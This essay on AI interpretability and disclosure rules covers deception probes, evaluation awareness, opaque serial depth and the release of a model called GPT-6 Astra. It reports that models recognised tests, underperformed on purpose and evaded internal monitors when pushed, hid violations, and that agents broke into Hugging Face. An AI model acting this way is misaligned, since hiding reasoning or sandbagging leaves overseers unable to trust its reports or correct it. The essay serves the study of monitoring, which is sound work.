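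To train or check a probe, researchers need responses that they already know to be lies, and in practice they get them by constructing situations in which a model will lie. The probe then learns whatever distinguishes those lies from the honest answers in the set. That might be deception in general, something narrower such as playing a role or writing about a secret, or even the artificial setting. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that linear probes can also tell test-like contexts from real ones. High accuracy on more scenarios of the same kind does not show which of these the probe learned.

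Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe catches 95 of those but also flags 9,999 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Staff who learn this will probably stop reading the alarms carefully. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the probe misses more lies.

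Probes with high scores may also become less reliable once models have to pass them. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to produce activations that pass the probe without changing how the model behaves. A developer could also do this by accident, which is why Amodei warns against training on interpretability tests.

Probes have at least done better here than some other internal tools. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 paper by DeLeeuw and colleagues, *The Secret Agenda*, as evidence that automatically labelled sparse autoencoder features detect deception poorly. A feature with "deception" in its label may activate on stories about liars but not when the model itself lies.

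A probe can also help diagnose a fault that a test has already exposed. In another result they cite, a probe found that in some reasoning models the tendency to refuse a harmful request was strong during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Anyone could see from the output that the model had failed to refuse, but only the internals showed that it had been heading toward a refusal. An engineer can tell from this that the problem lies near the end of the process.

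### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. In 2025 he went further and argued that interpretability will not be a reliable way to detect deception in very advanced AI. He was writing in a personal capacity and had once believed that it would be.

He argues that people who favour examining a model's internals for deception hold the two methods to different standards. They correctly point out that no amount of good behaviour can rule out deception, but then assume that a clean result from the internals could. He grants that their reasoning is attractive, because a capable deceiver can say whatever its examiners want to hear, while faking its own internal processing seems much harder. But the tools' results contain errors, and superposition may hide concepts from them even when the model isn't trying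 to obscure anything, so an auditor who finds no sign of a hidden aim can't conclude that there is none.

Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. That is not quite the same measure as the share of deceptive responses a probe catches, but a probe that catches 99 per cent of them still misses ten times as many as that standard would allow, and one that catches 95 per cent misses fifty times as many. Nanda doubts that anyone could be so sure of any complicated property of a complicated system in situations nobody can predict. He is less confident about the long run, because AI systems that do research might find better methods.

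He concludes that researchers should keep looking inside models, but as one of many imperfect methods used together, because neither approach is reliable enough alone. The other methods include reading the chain of thought, asking several copies of a model the same question and comparing their answers, and setting up situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Interpretability is valuable in this combination if it fails in different cases from the other methods.

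The earlier example shows how much that condition matters. Two checks might each miss half of all hidden aims and raise no false alarms. If their misses are independent, only a quarter of hidden aims get past both, and passing both lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If both miss the same half, the second check adds nothing, and the chance stays at 5.3 per cent, where the first check left it. A behavioural test and a probe could plausibly fail in different cases, because one depends on what the model does and the other on what its activations contain. They could also fail together, as they would with the agent that has no plan until the day it acts.

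Seth and Sankarapu had already addressed much the same criticism in two of the five objections they consider. One is that interpretability is too immature to be worth a regulator's effort. They reply that they propose a voluntary trial, not a legal requirement. The other, which they call the strongest objection to their proposal, is that it would replace fragile evidence from tests with equally fragile evidence from internals that appears more scientific. They would therefore ask for several kinds of internal evidence and trust none of them alone. If even that cannot be made reproducible, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

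They are closer to Nanda on this than their title suggests. Barez and colleagues, who are more committed to mechanistic interpretability than either, agree that standard behaviour-based safety methods are not reliable against a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. But they also list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of their own field. The remaining disagreement is whether the extra evidence is worth the effort of getting it. For an agent that handles a bank's payments it probably is, because a modest reduction in the chance of a hidden aim matters a good deal there, and the alternative is to run more tests that the agent may recognise.

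### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic now uses its interpretability tools to examine the tests themselves. A model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought, and then only its activations could reveal it. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company ran automated audits in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

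If the readouts are right, awareness of being tested influenced something the model did in more than two fifths of the audits Anthropic uses to judge the model's character. That figure could be too high if the judge saw connections that were not there, or too low if the readouts missed some. Nobody has an independent count of how often the model recognised a test.

The post's criticism is that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of its audits. If none of the misbehaviour occurred in the 43 per cent where awareness shaped a choice, the rate in the other 57 per cent would be 3.5 per cent, which might be the better guide to real use. If all of it occurred in the 43 per cent, the tests would make the model look worse than it is, as Hsu and Arnesen found with warnings. A reader who has only the overall rate and the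 43 per cent cannot tell these cases apart.

Researchers can check, at least roughly, whether a model's representation of being in a test affects its behaviour by altering that part of its activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025, it changed how often a model complied with harmful requests, among other things. Such an experiment would come closer to mechanistic understanding than a readout of the activations does.

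Anthropic draws modest conclusions from its evidence. Business Standard reports that, in the Risk Report, the company accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, that it measures this imperfectly, and that behavioural tests may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear. It has begun to build test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more convincing, and it intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside these tests. So far, looking inside the models has mainly helped the company judge how far to trust its own tests, and the readouts have given it reasons to trust them less.

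## Where could the line for disclosure be drawn?

Under a strict reading, a duty to disclose that "no human understands" a model would apply to every large neural network, because nobody knows the full general algorithm of any of them. The bank's payment agent, a translation app and the dog spotter would all need the notice. Under a loose reading, the duty would apply to almost nothing, because researchers can explain fragments of many models and a developer could claim that this counts as some understanding.

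A notice on every model would need no line at all, but a bank choosing between two agents would find it on both.

A disclosure rule could distinguish between models by how much of a model's behaviour someone can explain, its architecture, its ability to reason without writing anything down, its overall capability, or the decisions people use it for.

### The share of behaviour that someone can explain

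The most direct rule would require a notice whenever the developer can explain less than, say, half of what its model does, but it is hard to decide what to count. Amodei estimated that features covered about 3 per cent of a model's concepts, and Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent was for neuron poles, so neither measures how much of a model's behaviour can be explained.

A better test is how well an explanation predicts what the model will do, but even that score can mislead. Suppose a lending model approves 95 of every 100 applicants. The explanation "it approves everyone" predicts 95 per cent of its decisions and explains nothing. A fairer score subtracts what a trivial guess would achieve:

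share explained = (accuracy of explanation − accuracy of trivial guess) / (1 − accuracy of trivial guess)

The explanation "It approves everyone" now scores zero. One that is right about 98 applicants in 100 scores (0.98 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 60 per cent, so the lender would not need a notice. Yet if both errors concern people the model refused, the explanation is wrong about two of the five refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for one.

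The score also depends on which inputs the developer chooses, and someone could predict a model's outputs without understanding its mechanism. No current method can produce such a score for a whole commercial model, so all the leading models would fall on the same side of the line. The line might become useful if interpretability improves a great deal.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Architecture is an easier basis for the line because the developer chooses it and can describe it before training begins. The architectural feature that matters most is how much a model can compute before it has to produce text a person can read.

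An ordinary language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long calculation has to go through the chain of thought.

Some newer designs remove or loosen this limit. A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. A 60-layer model that loops four times does 240 layers' worth of calculation without extra weights.

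COCONUT, a design from researchers at Meta, goes further by feeding the model's final activations back into the first layer as the input for the next step, in place of a written token. The model can take many of these latent reasoning steps before it writes a word.

Activations can also carry far more information than a word can. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a list of 262,144 (2¹⁸), so a token carries at most 18 bits. The activations that pass between its layers for one token are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as much. This capacity attracts developers, though a model would not necessarily use all of it.

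Researchers may learn to read some of these hidden steps. A team at Google DeepMind has argued that it can often work out what the activations encode in DiffusionGemma, a model that passes activations as well as text from one step to the next. But such readings can mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes on every loop of a tiny looped model with 2.3 million weights, using a task whose input leaked information about the reward. The probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before it was trained on the task and probes on the input alone, so the scores were no evidence about what the loops had computed.

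### Counting hidden steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind published *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, which proposes a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a model could do.

They break a model's calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers at a time. Operations that can happen at the same moment count as one step, and an operation that has to wait for another's result counts as a further step. Opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path that does not pass through readable text:

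opaque serial depth = min over circuits C of (max over unreadable paths P in C of the length of P)

A circuit is one way of arranging operations to produce the model's output. Taking the minimum depth across circuits prevents a clumsily written program from making a model look deep. The circuit must also be a reasonable size, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would give any model a small depth. Nobody can find the minimum for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds, each based on the best circuit someone has found.

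Depth matters because, under widely believed conjectures in the theory of computation, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can otherwise solve in a reasonable time, including certain planning problems. A shallow model would need its chain of thought to solve these. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it does not give the number of steps at which a payment agent could plan a theft without writing any of it down. Any particular line is therefore a matter of judgement.

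Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, published its own version of the measure in September 2026. The later paper, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gives this approximation for a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

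The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers, and the context length is how many tokens the model can take into account at once. The brackets mean "round up".

The logarithms come from addition. To add eight numbers, a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one, which takes three rounds (log₂ 8). Each layer performs four large sums one after another, and the length of each depends on the hidden size. Attention also sums information across the whole context. The constant 17 is made up of 7 rounds for a sum over 128 numbers inside attention, 2 more because one of the four large sums is four times as long as the others, and 8 for smaller operations.

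Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context length of 131,072 (2¹⁷):

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The approximation seems to work well. It gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues got by going through the network operation by operation.

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning still has a depth of 5,160, because every token is readable and the count restarts after each one. If the developer runs the whole stack of layers four times for each token, the depth rises to 20,640. If the model instead takes 1,000 latent reasoning steps in a row, the depth rises to 5,160,000.

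For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found depths of no more than 17,000 in open-source models that write out their chain of thought. They do not know the depths of the leading commercial models but would be surprised if any were more than twice that. The looped model's depth is slightly above the top of the known range, and the latent reasoner's is about 300 times the top of that range.

Ordinary progress raises depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. If that computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double roughly every three and a half years. A developer who loops a model twice doubles its depth in a single release.

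A rule that only limited the number of loops per token would not always limit the depth. Language models save some of their activations for each token so that later tokens can use them. In one variant of the looped design, different loops share these saved activations, so the first loop on a new token can use results from the last loop on the previous token. A hidden chain of calculation can then continue from token to token, and the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if a model can store activations in a lasting memory and reuse them in later conversations, its layers and context length no longer limit its depth.

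### What counts as readable text

The count restarts at every piece of readable output, so the result depends heavily on which output is considered readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at how the developer trained the model, on the theory that a model that learned to write by imitating people probably uses words in roughly their ordinary sense.

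Redwood's version relies on training history. Output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which may be code, images or audio as well as prose.
- The developer has not added new symbols or raw activations to what the model can output at that point.
- The developer has not rebuilt or directly trained the model to use the output as a code for some other kind of data.

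Training also must not send corrections backwards through the output the way it does through activations, because that would shape the output to suit the next layer rather than a human reader.

These conditions exclude a chain of thought in an invented vocabulary and the blending of several possible words into one input. But they include a chain of thought that has turned to gibberish, so "readable" here means something closer to "descended from readable text". Training on hard problems can make a model's reasoning drift away from normal language, and under Redwood's definition this drift doesn't change the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues defined depth this way so that a developer could work it out before training the model.

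A stricter definition could require the chain of thought to remain legible, but developers might then train it to look like clean English, which could make it tidier without making it a more accurate record of the model's reasoning. Another could use a test in which a second program rewords each step of the reasoning to see whether the model still reaches the same answers. If the reasoning depends on the ordinary meaning of the words, rewording should make little difference. We don't know how well today's models would do on a strict version of this test, and nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet.

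A simpler rule would ignore training history and limit how many bits pass from one step to the next. COCONUT would then count as deep, but a model that reasoned in invented symbols would not, even though people could not read those either.

Text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly, are hard to classify. If only text passes from one draft to the next, their depth is low on either version of the measure. But Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the intermediate drafts would be much harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, and say it might be reasonable to classify these models as deep.

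### What the count gets wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has a misleadingly high score. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 (61 × 2 × 100). But a run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They think a company in this position could easily justify leaving out such steps by disclosing how little computation they involve.

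Kimi K3, another open model, is a less clear case. Its high depth comes from a form of attention that carries information forward in a running summary. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but less concerning than the same depth reached by adding layers. A regulator would need to make judgements like these for many new designs.

The measure also misses some effects of training. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought within a single pass. The model then writes down less of its reasoning, but its depth does not change because it has the same layers. A shallow model can also learn from the output of a deep one and may pick up skills that it could not have developed alone. Sheffield and colleagues would like companies to disclose when they train a model this way.

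Depth also misses some of the work done by groups of agents. Suppose 100 copies of the 60-layer model each make one pass over a problem and send their activations to another copy, which makes one more pass. The longest path runs through only two passes, so the depth is 10,320, well within the range of existing models. Yet the group has done 101 passes' worth of work without writing anything, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that AI models do together without passing through readable text. Redwood likewise warns, in its September proposal for company reporting, that agents which share saved activations could communicate in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth.

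Most importantly for a duty to disclose, depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, not how well anyone understands it. A credit model with 50 inputs and two layers of 256 neurons has a depth of only 27 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, but it has almost 80,000 weights, and its owner may not know why it refused a particular applicant. Conversely, the rescaling procedure in DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds thousands of steps, and engineers understand it completely.

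Depth is also a poor guide to a model's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on a design with 91 billion weights, of which only about 11 billion are active for any one token. Its depth came out at 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has roughly an eighth as many weights in total.

These are good reasons not to treat a low depth as a sign that a model is safe or well understood. They matter less for detecting a switch to latent reasoning, because the DeepSeek error is at most a few-fold, while 1,000 latent steps multiply the depth by 1,000.

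### Ability without written steps

A developer could also measure hidden reasoning directly, by recording the hardest problems the model can solve without a chain of thought. This is closer to what people want to know than the number of layers is, because a deep network may never learn to use its depth.

Almost any improvement to a model will probably raise its score without written reasoning, so a fixed line would soon cover every new release. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing this score with the model's overall ability instead. Suppose the score rose by one point in past models for every two points of overall improvement. If a new design improves by four points overall, the trend predicts a two-point rise in the score without written reasoning. A six-point rise would suggest that the design had moved a good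 deal of reasoning out of the written text.

The test result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's ability. A low score may reflect deliberate underperformance or a lack of effort, not a lack of ability. Training the model on similar problems would draw out more of its existing ability, but could also teach it something it could not do before. Two honest testers could therefore report quite different scores for the same model, while two engineers who apply the same rules to the same architecture should calculate much the same depth.

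Sheffield and colleagues also prefer depth because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. That argument is strong when a developer is choosing a design, but weaker for a notice at release, when the model already exists and the developer could publish both figures.

### Capability and use

The line could be drawn at a certain level of capability, regardless of how the model works. The argument is that a flaw nobody understands can cause more harm in a more capable model. Redwood Research would apply its reporting scheme to "near-frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes models that a company uses only internally.

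A line set relative to the best current models would rise as the field advances, so lawmakers would not have to keep raising it. But it would also exempt models for reasons unrelated to whether anyone understands them. If a developer finishes a model in January and delays its release until rivals have moved well ahead, the model might no longer qualify, even though nobody understands it any better. The line could also exempt a slightly weaker model that has many more users than the best one.

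Lawmakers could instead require disclosure for any system trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers know precisely how much computation they used and can estimate it before training. The threshold would become outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and it would not cover small models that make important decisions.

A line based on use would cover the bank's credit model, however small or shallow, because the model helps decide who gets a loan. Such a line best fits the argument that people should be told about risks they did not choose. It fits less well with a notice on the day of release, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything that customers will do with it. The duty would therefore have to fall largely on deployers, and begin when they put the model to a use that the line covers.

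Deployers could also dispute whether a model makes decisions at all. The parties in the nH Predict lawsuit disagree about whether the tool decided claims or only helped staff to plan, and a rule that covered only models that make "decisions" would raise the same dispute about every tool of this kind. Covering any model that informs a high-stakes decision would avoid the dispute, but would also include a lot of ordinary office software.

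The lines cover quite different systems. The examples below are invented, and the depth line is Redwood's highest figure for an open model. The small research model has 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 and a context length of 1,024, which gives a depth of 804 for one pass and 804,000 for 1,000 latent steps.

| System | Less than half explained | Depth above 17,000 | Near-frontier | High-stakes use |
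|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's small credit network | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| A leading chatbot of ordinary design, used for recipes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A leading agent that reasons in activations, used for payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small research model that takes 1,000 latent steps | Probably | Yes | No | No |

Only the payment agent would require a notice wherever the line was drawn. A rule based on depth alone would require one for a harmless research model but not for the network that refuses people loans.

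### Designs just below the line

Suppose a law required a notice for any model with a depth above 17,000. Redwood has not proposed this and treats depth only as a figure for companies to report. The 60-layer model has a depth of 15,480 with three loops and 20,640 with four, so its developer would have a reason to stop at three. If deeper hidden reasoning is riskier, it is good that the law discourages it. But some designs allow the number of loops to vary from one answer to the next. A developer could release the model with three loops and allow more later, so the law would have to apply to the greatest depth the model reaches in use.

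The developer could stay below the line in other ways that would not keep the reasoning visible. Doubling the hidden size of the 60-layer model to 16,384 would give each layer about four times as many weights but raise the depth by less than 5 per cent, to 5,400. The model could then process far more in parallel in each pass. The developer could also divide the work among agents that exchange activations.

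More blatantly, a developer could translate a model's activations into a long passage of text after each pass and translate the text back into activations before the next. The reasoning would appear to go through readable text, but the words might be only a code for the activations. Redwood's conditions rule this out because the developer has trained the text to stand for another kind of data, but a person would have to check for that because a formula can't detect it.

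A developer could even lower a model's measured depth without changing the model. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 5,728 according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, 4,490 when they count by hand, and 1,954 by Redwood's rules, which allow a single step to do more. All three figures are upper bounds. If a law set a threshold without specifying a method, companies would have a reason to choose the method that gave the most favorable figure. Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, applying the same method and effort to both. OpenAI did something similar when it said that GPT-6 Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although GPT-4's architecture is not public.

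A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. At a growth rate of 22% a year, an ordinary model that starts at 5,160 would reach 17,000 in about six years without any loops. The notice would then gradually come to cover every leading model, as a strict reading of "no human understands it" does today. Until then, buyers might assume that somebody understands any model without the notice, which would be false for nearly all of them.

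If developers had to publish the depth itself, they would have no incentive to stop just short of the line, because the public could see that 16,900 and 17,100 are almost the same. The rule would still have to specify who must publish, and capability and use are a better basis for that than depth because both affect how much harm a flaw could do. A developer near the frontier would then report its model's depth whatever the figure was. A bank that used a small network to refuse loans would have to disclose that nobody could fully explain the network, even if its depth was only 27.

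## What did the release of GPT-6 Astra show about disclosure?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. On the same day it reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in the model's design might help to explain this, but the public learned of that change from a leak, reported in the press two days earlier, rather than from an OpenAI announcement.

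### The report of 1 September

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim, and the technique was recurrent depth, the looped design in which a model reuses its layers.

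That day, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, a post about the coming model in which it promised to describe its safety tests in the system card at launch. It also said it would deploy Astra with extra monitoring of the chain of thought. Gizmodo later contrasted this plan with the system card's finding that the chain of thought had become less informative.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on the Wednesday. "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting," he wrote, as quoted by TNW (2026). He said the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that its current leading models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

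Some of the reporting was confused, because at least three claims were circulating. One was that Astra used recurrent depth. Pachocki did not deny this, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. The newsletter Understanding AI later described this looped design as a fact. Another claim was that Astra reasoned in "neuralese", a private form of thought that people cannot read. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) came close to saying this, and OpenAI rejected the claim. TNW mentions reports of a third claim, that OpenAI had deliberately limited what people could see to make the model more capable. OpenAI told Mills that Astra did write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Mills notes that OpenAI disputed The Information's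 report, without specifying which part.

Pachocki's depth figure rules out a model that takes a thousand hidden steps between words. Hashim adds that GPT-4 could not do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. But the comparison was with a model from 2023, and customers in September 2026 were moving from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as the model it replaced. Pachocki's statement would also be true if Sol and Astra had the same depth.

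### What OpenAI published with the model

The fifth of seven points about the launch in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that Astra's monitorability had decreased. Astra had more control over its own chain of thought than Sol, and its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without a monitor detecting it, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company had seen no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggested that the danger was mostly limited to tasks needing little reasoning. It also considered Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

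The measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the main set of tests, the model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or all of them. OpenAI scores it with

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of violations and clears 90 per cent of innocent runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run catches every violation but scores zero, because it clears no innocent runs.

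Monitors given only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors given everything. Monitors given only the actions scored higher, but OpenAI did not present all of this as progress. On one test, Astra's violations were easier to catch because it was worse at hiding them, and the company noted that the model was no less inclined to hide them.

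Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but that doesn't help someone who uses the model with its usual length of reasoning. In an invented example, a monitor catches 80 per cent of violations when the reasoning is long and 30 per cent when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If Sol writes at length in 80 per cent of runs and Astra in 40 per cent, the monitor catches 70 per cent of Sol's violations and 50 per cent of Astra's.

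On two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even at equal length. One of them adds a patient's opinion to a medical question to see whether it influences the answer. The opinion did influence Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader would have learned more from the answer than from the chain of thought.

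OpenAI also measured how well each model could follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning, because a model that can shape its chain of thought on request might also be able to shape it to mislead whoever reads it.

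OpenAI was still looking for the cause of the increase in control. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it during training, and quite confident that architectural changes did not explain the increase. The second statement covers only Astra's control over its chain of thought, though readers could easily take it as an answer to The Information. A looped design should mainly increase how much a model can work out without a chain of thought, and OpenAI reported that this had increased as well. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage this way might have grown about tenfold.

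Outsiders soon found something similar. In one independent test, quoted in Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20 per cent of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites two more posts on the subject. These results are compatible with Pachocki's figure, because training can teach a model to do more with the same depth.

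### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI argued that a weaker monitor mattered less because Astra behaved better than Sol. It regards a model's good conduct as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. This is a version of the view that no one needs to understand a well-tested system.

Some of the evidence is strong. After it had finished training Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether models respect warnings. Sol tried to get round the obstacle in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real tasks from its own programmers, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

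That comparison is imperfect because OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, which had become less revealing. The monitor may therefore have caught a smaller share of serious misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. The improvement from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra would disappear if the catch rate for Astra were only 47 per cent (34/73) of the rate for Sol. So large a drop seems unlikely for actions such as deleting a customer's data, which leave a record outside the chain of thought, but a smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement.

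Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, was more cautious. At the highest setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's aims. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the wording of OpenAI's claim. He argues in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that results on everyday test cases cannot show that a model is "better aligned", and that a company which means "better on the evals" should write that. His complaint about the headline is fair, but the body of the card is more carefully worded. On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

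### Why researchers were alarmed

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* reports that he feared AI would move entirely to reasoning in activations, leaving no record that people could read. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought that scaling up the technique could make monitoring impossible. Mowshowitz wanted legislation to stop laboratories from racing towards unreadable models.

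Several of the experts that Fortune (2026) consulted did not necessarily think that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. This is the problem of two rivals who would both prefer to hold back but cannot see each other's designs. In this case the rivals learned of the design from a leak before the model was released, which is as early as they could have learned of it under any disclosure rule. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar approaches, so knowing what a competitor has done may encourage imitation as easily as restraint.

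The two sides had agreed about the underlying problem a year earlier. Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described readable reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. OpenAI's staff did not play down the change afterwards. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll as "deeply worried" by the trend. Pachocki told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. In his essay "An Alien Mind", which OpenAI published a few days later, he called for extreme caution and wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though he thought broader measures were also needed.

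Readable reasoning may always have been too fragile to be a lasting safeguard, in which case losing some of it early is no great surprise and effort should go into replacements. Mowshowitz agrees that it is fragile, and writes in *Astra is hard to monitor* that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it. OpenAI names several possible replacements in the system card, including monitoring activations and training models to confess. But the evidence on probes suggests that the replacements are not ready, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that reading the chain of thought "may be one of the few effective methods" for supervising very advanced models. Because this safeguard may fail soon, customers need to hear about its condition with each release.

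### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety department. Korbak and Balesni are listed first and second on the 2025 paper. Understanding AI reports what each side has said.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent testing organisation. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company information. He says he never did. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access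 for recruiting, that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this in an open letter, the company issued a statement on behalf of its research leaders describing a "significant breach of trust". It said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it encourages internal discussion of them.

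Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says that all three had been pressing for the industry to commit to preserving that ability, which meant talking to outsiders every day. In their letter, they ask companies that rely on monitorability for safety not to proceed with developments that reduce it further. They also deny a rumour within OpenAI that they were The Information's source. The public statements don't settle which account is right. OpenAI's remaining employees have to judge what they can safely tell an outside investigator, and outsiders depend on those employees for information that the company's documents omit.

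### OpenAI's account in November

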